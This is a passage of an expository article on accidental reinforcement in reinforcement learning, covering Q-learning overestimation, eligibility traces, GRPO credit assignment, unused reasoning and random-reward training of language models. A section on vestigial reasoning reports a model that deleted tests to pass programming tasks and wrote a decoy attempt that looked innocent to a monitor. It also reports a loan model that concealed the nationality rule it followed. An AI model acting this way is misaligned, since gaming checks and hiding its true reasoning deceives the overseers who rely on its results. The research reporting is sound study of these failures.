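Each bet returned the player to the same table, so the inflated estimate became part of its own target. Van Hasselt used γ = 0.95 and a step size that shrank as one over the number of updates. With these settings, an overestimate shared by all the bets fades in proportion to the number of updates to the power −0.05, so 56% of an error from the first update would remain after 100,000 updates. A step size that shrank more slowly reduced the values to a little under $10. Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values under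 standard conditions, but here the learner would keep preferring losing bets for a very long time.

More experience does not always remove the bias quickly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that, in a small task with a standard step-size schedule, the expected overestimate after n episodes is at least of order σ√(k log k) / √n, where k is the number of actions and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This lower bound is larger when rewards are noisier or there are more actions.

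### Letting separate experience judge the choice

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. It uses one set to find the action with the highest estimate and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example with ten worthless actions, luck that raises an action's estimate in one set doesn't affect the other, so the chosen action's value there averages 0 instead of 1.54. When the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the highest value because it sometimes picks an inferior action.

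On the roulette task, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much sooner than ordinary Q-learning. In a small grid world with noisy rewards, it also earned more, even though its value estimates were about as inaccurate. A learner's choices depend on how its estimates compare with one another, so it can behave better without having more accurate estimates.

The remedy was only partly effective in large networks. The usual version, Double DQN, trains a single network and uses an older copy of it for the second set of estimates, so the two sets share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of estimates, with most of the network shared, reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Training two separate networks reduced overestimation further,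 often to the point of underestimation, but improved the overall score over Double DQN by only 23%, compared with 31% for the shared network.

Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate limits on overestimates and underestimates. The limit on underestimates is tighter because the maximum can amplify only positive errors. These are worst-case limits, so the difference need not appear in every run. *QSIM* (2026) considers teams of agents, where every combination of their actions counts as an option. Its upper limit on the bias grows with the square root of the number of agents.

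Another approach is to replace the maximum with an average over the actions the policy would take. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added random noise to both kinds of target. The maximum made learning faster, but the values settled too high. The noise hardly affected the average.

Even when targets don't take a maximum, an error in a late estimate can spread to earlier ones. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained learners on a task that required memorizing a sequence of hundreds or thousands of correct choices. Errors grew with distance from the end, and larger networks did not fix this. Targets that added up 64 actual rewards before using an estimate worked much better, because errors passed through fewer estimates.

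### Credit by recency

Eligibility traces offer a gradual way to use more of the actual rewards. They give each state a temporary mark when the learner visits it, and later surprises change the values of marked states. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe the standard method, TD(λ). At every step, the learner calculates

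δ = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

where V is the estimated value of a state and δ measures how much better things went than expected. It multiplies every trace by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then changes each state's value by α × δ × its trace. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly credit fades. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, a state visited ten steps before an unexpected reward gets 35% as much credit as the current one, and a state visited fifty steps before gets 0.5%. Traces can mark pairs of states and actions in the same way.

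This is the closest formal counterpart to Skinner's explanation of his pigeons' rituals. A state gets credit because it came shortly before the reward, whether or not the state helped produce the reward. Unlike in Skinner's account, learning in TD(λ) depends on surprise. When a fully expected reward arrives, δ is zero and nothing is strengthened. If that reward fails to arrive, the values of the states that came before it fall.

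The idea also came from biology. According to Daley and colleagues, Harry Klopf suggested in 1972 that a neuron stays eligible to learn for a short time after firing. Klopf considered credit that rises and then falls, which might suit actions with delayed effects, but later models used a trace that only fades. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) fitted such models to human choices and found that traces faded with a time constant of about 10 seconds, even if people made other decisions meanwhile. At that rate, an action 10 seconds before a reward gets about 37% of the credit of one immediately before it, and an action 30 seconds before gets about 5%.

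Crediting recent events is crude, but Daley and colleagues prove that methods whose credit never increases with delay converge on the correct values for a fixed policy. One lucky reward may raise the estimated value of irrelevant states, but repeated experience corrects it. Ignoring recency can prevent convergence. In their two-state example with no rewards, delaying the credit by one step moved the estimates further and further from the correct value of zero for almost any starting point.

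Thrun and Schwartz had suggested traces as a partial remedy for overestimation, since actual rewards replace some of the inflated estimates. Longer traces also add noise, because they expose each value to more of the chance events that follow. When γ and λ both equal 1, credit does not fade, so an early state receives as much as a late one.

### Avoidance, enthusiasm and drift

A value learner can develop a ritual even when its alternatives are equally good. Suppose it chooses between opening with "Note that" and "Observe that", each of which earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both estimates start at 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the learner always picks the phrase with the higher estimate. After a few losses with one phrase, it switches to the other, and the first phrase's estimate stays frozen at a low value. It switches back only when the current estimate falls even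 lower, so each switch leaves behind a lower frozen estimate than the last. If the frozen value is 0.3, five straight losses from 0.5 are enough to trigger a switch. If it is 0.2, nine are needed. The learner therefore switches often at first but ends up using one phrase for very long periods. The habit persists because the estimate for the unused phrase is outdated and too low. The estimate for the phrase in use is about right, even though the learner may appear to have a growing preference for it.

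This differs from neutral drift under policy gradients because new samples move a value estimate back toward its correct value, while the logit of a neutral habit has no correct value to return to.

Occasional random choices can therefore correct a value learner's low estimate of a phrase it avoids. As it keeps trying the phrase, the estimate rises back to about 0.5, and luck then decides which phrase it uses next. A policy-gradient learner, by contrast, can sample both phrases thousands of times without any systematic push back to even odds. If either kind of learner has instead locked in on a worse action, new samples of the better action provide evidence that it earns more.

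## One reward for a long sequence of steps

Eligibility traces assign less credit to earlier steps than to later ones, whereas GRPO with a single reward for the whole response assigns the same credit to every token.

Suppose a model gets four of eight responses to a problem right, so the advantages are again +1 for right responses and −1 for wrong ones. Three of the right responses and one of the wrong ones contain "Let me look at this with fresh eyes". The phrase gets a net push of 3 − 1 = +2, although the phrase didn't help produce the right answers.

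The responses without the phrase also affect the phrase's probability, p. As before, a response with the phrase changes the logit in proportion to advantage × (1 − p), and a response without it changes the logit in proportion to −advantage × p. The four responses with the phrase contribute 2(1 − p) and the other four contribute 2p, so the total is 2 for any p. If the trainer averages over the eight responses and uses a step size of 0.1, the logit rises by 0.025, the same increase as from one lucky use of the phrase in the earlier coin-toss example.

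Such accidents are common. When four of eight responses are right and four contain a useless phrase, the phrase gets a net push of +2 or more in about 24% of groups, −2 or less in another 24%, and zero in about 51%.

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) suggest that crediting a response as a whole teaches a model to reproduce entire successful responses as templates, though they did not test this directly. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the gradients from eight responses pointed in only about two independent directions, no more than those from two responses.

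Steps that get equal credit can still change by different amounts. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) write in *Beyond Uniform Credit* that the filler "Let me think" gets the same gradient update as the calculation "23+45=68". Strictly, only the advantage is the same, and the update barely changes the probability of a phrase that the model already writes nearly every time.

A token's update also includes credit for everything else in the response. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the advantage as a sum of contributions from individual tokens, which nobody can observe directly. The update for token t is then

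aₜ ∇ log πₜ + (sum of the other tokens' contributions) × ∇ log πₜ

where aₜ is the token's own contribution. The first term is signal, and the second is noise as far as token t is concerned. If a response has 1,000 tokens whose contributions are independent and equally variable, the noise is typically about 32 times as large as the signal.

### Credit shared among teammates

The same problem arises when several agents share a reward. In the video game Roller Champions, two teams of three skate around an oval arena, carry a ball past checkpoints and try to score. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, trained agents to play it with PPO. To encourage teamwork, they gave every member of a team the same reward and penalized a team whenever its opponents earned one. An agent could therefore be rewarded for a teammate's goal while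 skating in circles at the other end of the arena.

Iskander and colleagues recognized that this made the agents prone to superstition, and cited the study of deceptive games by Bontrager and colleagues. To counter it, they used a larger batch, so that each update averaged over more experience. An agent that happened to be circling when a teammate scored was probably also circling at other times when nobody scored or the opponents did. If a batch contains enough of these occasions, the pushes for and against circling nearly cancel.

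If all six players contribute equally and independently to the variation in the score, the variance of an agent's return is six times what it would be if the return depended on that agent alone, so the batch must be roughly six times as large to compensate. By the same reasoning, a token that shares its reward with 999 others would need a batch about 1,000 times as large.

Iskander and colleagues also hid unavailable actions, such as a move the player had just used and could not yet repeat. Choosing an unavailable action does nothing, so any credit it receives is accidental. They describe hiding these actions as essential to overcoming superstition. Before they did this, training was unstable, and in runs with penalties the agents eventually stopped acting. They report no comparison of batch sizes, so their paper does not show how much the larger batch helped.

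### Right answers that contain wrong tokens

When all the tokens in a language model's response share the credit for a right answer, training can reinforce text that is plainly wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training of a 4-billion-parameter model on a geometry problem. The response began with a needless table, garbled some mathematical terms, switched briefly into Korean and inserted "You're absolutely right". It then restated the problem and reached the correct answer, 100. Because it was the only correct response in a group of eight, its advantage was 2.65, and GRPO applied that advantage to the garbled text as well as to the solution.

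To find out how often this happens, Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in above-average responses from a smaller model during its first 50 updates. Claude marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each stage they examined. The errors did not disappear during that period, but the counts do not show that reward was strengthening them, because they leave out the same kinds of error in wrong responses, where negative advantages make them less likely. If garbled text slightly lowers the chance of a right answer, the updates make it less likely on average.

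A simulation by Lou and colleagues shows more directly that shared credit slows learning. At each step, the learner chose among 100,000 actions, a few of which earned a reward of 1. One version credited each step with its own reward, and the other credited every step with the advantage of the whole sequence. The first version learned better in every setting, and its lead grew with longer sequences, fewer good actions and smaller groups. The steps in the simulation were independent, whereas an error in a language model's reasoning can cause errors in later steps.

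Lou and colleagues then reduced the positive credit for tokens that were much less likely than the model's own predictions would suggest. This affected about 2% of the tokens in above-average responses, but it raised average benchmark scores by 2.2 to 3.2 points across four models. With one model, the average score was 31.7 with this method, 28.6 with ordinary GRPO, and 27.0 when credit was reduced for an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. Part of the gain could come from limiting the large updates that rare tokens produce, which can destabilize training. But the method also scored higher on average than two others designed to limit such updates.

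### Useless steps that accompany success

The fresh-eyes phrase in the first example appeared mostly in right answers by chance. A useless phrase can also regularly appear in right answers because something earlier in the response leads to both the phrase and the right answer.

Suppose a model uses method A in half its attempts at a problem and method B in the other half. Method A succeeds 70% of the time and method B 30%. After choosing a method, the model writes "Note that" in 80% of its attempts with method A and 20% of those with method B. The phrase has no effect on the answer, but responses with it are right 62% of the time and those without it 38%.

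Even so, the updates do not, on average, make the phrase more likely after method A. Once the model has chosen that method, it succeeds 70% of the time with or without the phrase. A right answer with the phrase raises the phrase's logit in proportion to 0.2, and a right answer without it lowers the logit in proportion to 0.8. The first case is four times as common, so the two effects cancel.

However, training makes method A more likely because it earns more reward, and the phrase becomes more common along with it. If the model comes to use method A every time, the phrase's frequency rises from 50% to 80%. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. More training does not reverse this increase, since method A keeps earning more reward. Random changes in the phrase's frequency, by contrast, average out, although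 the frequency can drift a long way in the meantime.

The distinction is unusually clear in language models because they sample each token at random from probabilities that depend only on the text so far. Two responses that first differ at a certain token are therefore like two patients given different treatments in a randomized trial. If responses that continue with one phrase succeed more often than responses that continue with another, the choice of phrase causes the difference, perhaps by steering the model towards a better method. An opening phrase that seems useless to a reader can therefore deserve credit for the reward.

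### Reasoning the model no longer needs

Some text may persist because it was once useful. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares such text to vestigial organs. At first, a written step may help the model reach the right answer, so reward strengthens it. The model may later learn to produce the answer without the step, which then remains as a neutral habit. Here, "unused reasoning" means written reasoning steps that training has kept although the final answer does not depend on them.

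The post tests this idea on a model from an earlier experiment. Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to assess loan applications. Each application gave details such as the applicant's age, job, income, expenses and nationality. The model wrote an analysis and then a recommendation, and most of the reward depended on a hidden rule to approve Canadians and reject Americans. After training, the model followed the rule for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants but never gave nationality as a reason.

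For the post, Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation immediately.

| How the model answered | Recommendations that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| After writing its analysis | 99.5% |
| Immediately, with the original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediately, with instructions that asked only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

The model thus gave mostly the same answers without its reasoning, and the post attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar format. But about half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score around 50%. Without its reasoning, the model kept only 48% to 63% of its accuracy above that level.

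Another test suggests that the model used its reasoning when it produced any. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the application, left the reasoning unchanged and asked for the recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so most followed the written reasoning rather than the application. But nationality had already shaped that reasoning. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model wrote that a deficit of $1,090 was a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% of the recommendations stayed the same.

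The loan model therefore still used its reasoning, although that reasoning was partly replaceable. One commenter argued that the model relied on the text only temporarily, and that longer training would teach it to look only at the nationality in the application, leaving the analysis unused.

Arditi and colleagues also tried other hidden rules, some based on age, gender, education or income. They measured whether, before training, openly using the relevant detail correlated with correct answers. Training tended to make the model cite the detail more often if doing so had correlated with correct answers, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. The changes were modest, and the researchers warn that it is hard to judge whether a response relies on a detail. Ordinary credit assignment would produce this pattern if the written reasoning initially influenced the recommendation. For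 example, a rule that approved people with negative net income would penalize the model's usual argument that a surplus is good.

The post applies the same explanation, more tentatively, to an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When training rewarded only the outcome, the model wrote briefly that it would delete the tests. When training also penalized any mention of deleting them, the model wrote a long attempt at the real problem and then deleted the tests. The post suggests that early in training such attempts often came before a deletion, and that reward preserved them after they had stopped being useful. However, a monitor was reading the text, so the attempt may have helped earn the reward by making the response look innocent.

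### Would training remove useless text?

A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expected most useless text to disappear if developers penalized length, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on the kind of task it had trained on. The post's examples did not meet all of these conditions.

The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably solve the problem but advised against one because it might encourage the model to hide more meaning in fewer words. In the loan task, the model would probably stop writing any analysis. The author preferred to keep an unreliable record of what the model once considered.

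A length penalty works because it makes useless text, which would otherwise be neutral, lower the reward. If a penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens, a pointless digression of 500 tokens lowers the reward by 0.05, as much as a five-point fall in accuracy, while a pointless opening of ten tokens lowers it by only 0.001. In the earlier drift calculation, even an effect ten times that size hardly kept a habit from drifting, so a penalty that eliminates digressions could leave short phrases almost untouched.

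Another commenter asked about problems too hard to solve without written steps, such as a 20-line proof. The author expected unused reasoning there too, because a model might learn to do five lines' worth of work at once and still write out all 20.

### How much reasoning affects the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tracked this across many tasks using two measures.

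The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning, measures how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer immediately and record the probability of its original answer. They compare that probability with the one after the full reasoning, using a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They then average the result over all the cuts. A score of zero means the reasoning made no difference.

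Sufficiency of Reasoning measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers remove the final answer from the text and give the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. None had previously had this type of reasoning training. The reward depended only on the answer. In the main results, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. The other three models also ended with low scores on many tasks, although sufficiency generally rose in the 7-billion-parameter model.

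A low score could be misleading if the answer was settled early, say in the first 5% of the text, because most cuts would then come too late to matter and the average would be close to zero. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained models to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average about five percentage points less accurate than the ones that answered directly. On the remaining tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. This supports the view that the reasoning on the low-scoring tasks was not helping.

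In many cases, training probably kept unused reasoning rather than creating it. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning before answering, and tasks that began with low scores tended to end with them. Useless text can also shrink without a length penalty. By the end of training on one logic puzzle, the Llama model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt. The reward did not penalize length, although the researchers capped the reasoning at 1,024 tokens.

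Causal importance and sufficiency reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose in a separate run on hard mathematics problems, where accuracy went from 11% to 56% and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51. Unused reasoning seems most likely on tasks that a model can learn to do without writing out its reasoning.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they first trained the model to imitate a few worked explanations from a stronger model, with the final answers left out. They tested this on eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero.

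| Worked explanations used | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The other remedy added one of the two measures to the reward. This generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. The reasoning then affects the reward directly, so it is no longer neutral, but it isn't necessarily sound. For example, one model rewarded for causal importance filled two lists with dozens of unexplained numbers before answering.

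Unused steps also appear in much larger models. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in one reasoning step at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a step that repeats an earlier one can seem unnecessary while the earlier one is there. They counted a step as decorative if the average change in confidence was at most half a percentage point.

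On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Some decorative steps looked like careful checking. In one example, the model wrote a correct check of its work, but when the researchers altered the earlier numbers, it did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own shortened solutions. Its average response fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. These results show that much of the text was unnecessary, but not where it came from. People also write redundant steps and checks, and a model can learn to do so from their text before reinforcement learning begins.

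### Reasoning that people cannot read

An outcome reward does not favour readable words over unreadable ones that lead to the same answer, so unused text need not make sense. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that three, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to clear language for the final answer. The Claude models in the study produced more legible reasoning. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and reasoning became less legible as questions got harder.

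In the study, cutting off the reasoning at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%. This suggests that the models used some of the strange text, since removing unused text should do little harm. But a cut can remove useful steps along with the nonsense, and it forces the model to answer from an unfamiliar starting point.

A later test cast doubt on whether training had produced the strange text in R1. R1's weights are public, so many companies run it on their own servers, and a badly configured server can make it write nonsense. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the study's test of R1 on 100 hard science questions, using the same code but a different hosting company.

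| R1's responses | Original host | Different host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is harder to read) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from the new host scored above 5 for illegibility. Accuracy improved most on the questions that had produced the least legible reasoning, where the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. Much of R1's nonsense therefore seems to have come from a faulty server rather than accidental reinforcement.

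The original study's author accepted that the hosting problem undermined some of its claims, but still thought that models got some use out of illegible reasoning. The two results are compatible because cutting off the reasoning compares illegible text with no text, whereas changing the host compares it with ordinary text. R1 could have done better with illegible reasoning than with none, and better still with legible reasoning.

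## Language models trained on random rewards

Random-reward training assigns rewards independently of what the model did. Ordinary rewards reinforce both the behaviours that led to the reward and others that happened to occur alongside them, and researchers can rarely separate the two effects. If a coin toss decides the reward, no behaviour led to it, so any behaviour that training strengthens is reinforced by accident.

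In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that rewards decided by coin toss give a model no information about the right answers, as long as no other part of the training procedure uses the answer key. Replacing the key with a different one would leave the probability of every possible training run unchanged. Some models trained this way still became much better at mathematics, although the updates also average zero and might be expected to make a model drift aimlessly or get worse.

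### Higher scores from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using GRPO with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. They varied only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

| A response earned a reward of 1 if it | Gain on MATH-500 |
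|---|---|
| gave the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| gave the answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| gave a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| put any answer in a box, as the prompt asked | 13.8 points |
| won a coin toss | 21.4 points |

Only the coin-toss reward tests accidental reinforcement, because the other two depend on what the model writes. The box rule rewards the model for following instructions. The wrong-answer reward used answers that the model often gave, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these were close to the right value, so rewarding them still favoured largely correct reasoning.

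The model also improved when each response had a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward instead of 50%, although the speed varied. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no reward and so have no effect, but when only one response in a group is rewarded, its advantage is about 3.9. When the chance was zero, the model did not change.

A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model also improved with random rewards, but more slowly. Shao and colleagues report that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards.

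### A habit that grew

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, but it was still right in 60.9% of the answers with code and only 28.0% of those without. After training with rewards decided by coin toss, it used code in up to 95.6% of answers.

If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that less repetition may also have contributed. The untrained model often repeated itself, but usually not in answers with code.

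Researchers tested whether using code improved accuracy by making models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points, so using code helps only a model that can reason well in it.

A reward decided by coin toss doesn't favor any habit, even a useful one. Chance alone could have reduced the use of code as easily as increased it, so the direction of the change needs an explanation.

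### The clipping account

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping rule makes random rewards push the model in a consistent direction. The rule stops a response from pushing a token's probability further once that probability has moved about 20% from its value when the model wrote the response. The researchers made eight updates from each batch of responses. Clipping has no effect on the first update, because no probability has moved yet, but by the later updates some probabilities have passed the limit.

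When a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping cancels upward pushes but not downward ones. Without clipping, coin-toss rewards would make the two equally strong on average, so the average push is downward. Below the lower limit, clipping cancels downward pushes instead, and the average push is upward. Clipping therefore moves probabilities that have passed either limit back towards their earlier values.

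Clipping can raise the probability of a very likely token but never lower it. A token with a probability of 85% can fall below its lower limit of 68%, but it can't pass its upper limit, which would be 102%. A token at 2% has limits of 1.6% and 2.4%, so clipping can push its probability either way. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so over many batches the model should become more likely to write what it already tended to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes Python.

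Their measurements fit this account. With clipping, the average probability of the tokens in the model's responses rose during training and code became more common, but neither happened reliably without clipping. Shao and colleagues state in the abstract of a February 2026 revision that clipping can amplify existing habits, whereas the first version had left the exact mechanism open.

The results of the tests without clipping were not entirely clear. In some tests, Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so that no token could pass a limit. Those runs stayed stable, but they made one-eighth as many updates. In others, they removed the clipping rule and kept all eight updates. Those runs varied widely, and a few reached high scores. Shao and colleagues suggest that the noise "may accidentally reinforce certain reasoning patterns".

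### Does clipping explain the gains?

Chen and colleagues accept that clipping makes a model more certain but deny that this explains the higher scores. They start from a standard approximation for the change in policy entropy after one update:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(y), A(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of response y, A(y) is its advantage, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if likelier responses tend to have higher advantages. Rewarding likely responses therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding unlikely ones raises it. When coin tosses determine the rewards, the covariance is zero, so entropy should stay constant, but it changed in their experiments. They attribute the change to clipping and to smaller terms that the approximation omits, and they prove that clipping lowers entropy.

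Mao and colleagues summarize these experiments as showing that scores could improve whether entropy rose or fell, so a more certain model is not necessarily a better one. Chen and colleagues also argue that the correction from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They put it at no more than a seventeenth of the unclipped signal.

A small correction can still matter in a long run if it is steady. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal averages zero, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would catch up after about 17², or 289, updates. In practice the correction varies too, so it would take longer.

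An early set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues, most with random rewards, gives stronger evidence that clipping is not always necessary. No token passed a clipping limit at any of the 27,500 training steps, yet some of the random-reward runs made large gains.

### Leaked questions and a poor starting prompt

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that material from standard tests had leaked into the training data of Qwen2.5 models. Random rewards could then make a model better at recalling answers without making it better at solving new problems. In the same study, correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized, but random rewards did not.

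*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorized answers inside the network. It intervenes on individual layers and neurons, and reports that middle layers retrieve an answer and later layers adapt to it. However, the study treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This could include questions the model had become better at solving.

Some results in *Spurious Rewards* also suggest that familiarity with the questions matters. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition for high-school students, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the models' training data ended, all the rewards other than correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so small differences in score are weak evidence.

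Leaked questions are compatible with the idea that random rewards amplify existing habits, because recalling an answer can be such a habit. But leaked questions cannot explain every gain. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, and Mao and colleagues found improvements on newly generated problems.

Part of the gain may also come from how researchers tested the model. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) attribute the reported gains to evaluation artefacts and quirks of the algorithm. In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

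Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt. When they replaced the default instructions with meaningless placeholder Latin, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as large a gain as from random-reward training. Three ordinary prompts gave scores between 55.8% and 63.2%. The default prompt therefore made the untrained model look weaker than it was, and random rewards may partly have corrected for this. In a critique that covers this paper, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat the score a model can reach through better prompting alone.

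### Narrow and broad prompts

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues drew rewards at random between 0 and 1 and compared training on 100 mathematics problems with training on 10,000 varied prompts.

On the narrow set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics, as before, and its policy entropy stayed low. On the broad set, entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high, and the model hardly improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

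OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong tendency towards mathematics, did badly with both sets. On the broad set, entropy in a version already trained to follow instructions rose sharply after about 400 steps, and its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following collapsed at the same time. Versions with more stages of prior training took longer to collapse. On the narrow set, entropy fell slightly and the damage was mostly confined to mathematics.

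| OLMo 3 on the narrow set | Before | After about 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86% | about 32% |
| General knowledge | about 65% | about 62% |
| Following instructions | about 79% | about 77% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow training strengthens a model's existing tendencies, which helps if those tendencies are good. They think broad training rewards all kinds of behaviour equally and so erases what the model has learned. In the earlier drift equations, noise can flatten a policy even when the updates average zero.

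Clay and colleagues link the outcome of narrow training to the model's initial accuracy, but initial accuracy alone does not predict the outcome. OLMo 3 started at 86% on school mathematics and got much worse, while Qwen started at about 49% on harder problems and improved. A high initial score also leaves more room for decline.

The narrow set was also smaller, so the runs that used it repeated each prompt far more often. Clay and colleagues think this repetition makes the model more certain. Qwen's gains do not seem to require the repetition, since Shao and colleagues obtained them with a much larger collection of mathematics problems.

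### The same coin tosses for two checkpoints

To explain gains outside the Qwen-Math models, Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards harm an accurate model less because it writes fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. But it also writes more correct responses that could be penalized by chance. Their proposal therefore does more to explain why a strong model might suffer less harm than to explain why it would improve.

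Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the responses alone could explain the difference between models. They used two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 2. The earlier one came from the end of its main training on general text. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more selective material, including arithmetic problems. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses, and the researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same coin-toss rewards for both.

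There were 16 runs for each combination, and each run made 500 updates. The test consisted of 200 newly generated arithmetic problems.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average change | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
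| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses. Both checkpoints had the same number of rewarded wrong responses, so that number cannot explain the difference. The later checkpoint had abilities that a small change to its weights could bring out, even when the responses came from the weaker model.

The average gain in the second row is also misleading, because the run that went from 13.5% to 80% contributed about 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. In the last row, the 15 runs other than the best gained nearly 12 points on average, so a single lucky run does not account for the result.

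### How far luck can carry a model

Runs from the same checkpoint can end with very different scores through luck alone. Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint from the end of the selective stage 32 times, with coin-toss rewards for its own responses to arithmetic problems. The checkpoint initially scored about 20.5%. One run ended at 78%, and three gained more than ten points. But 15 ended at 5% or below, and the median final score was 6.75%. Random rewards therefore typically damaged the model severely, even though the best run looked like a great success.

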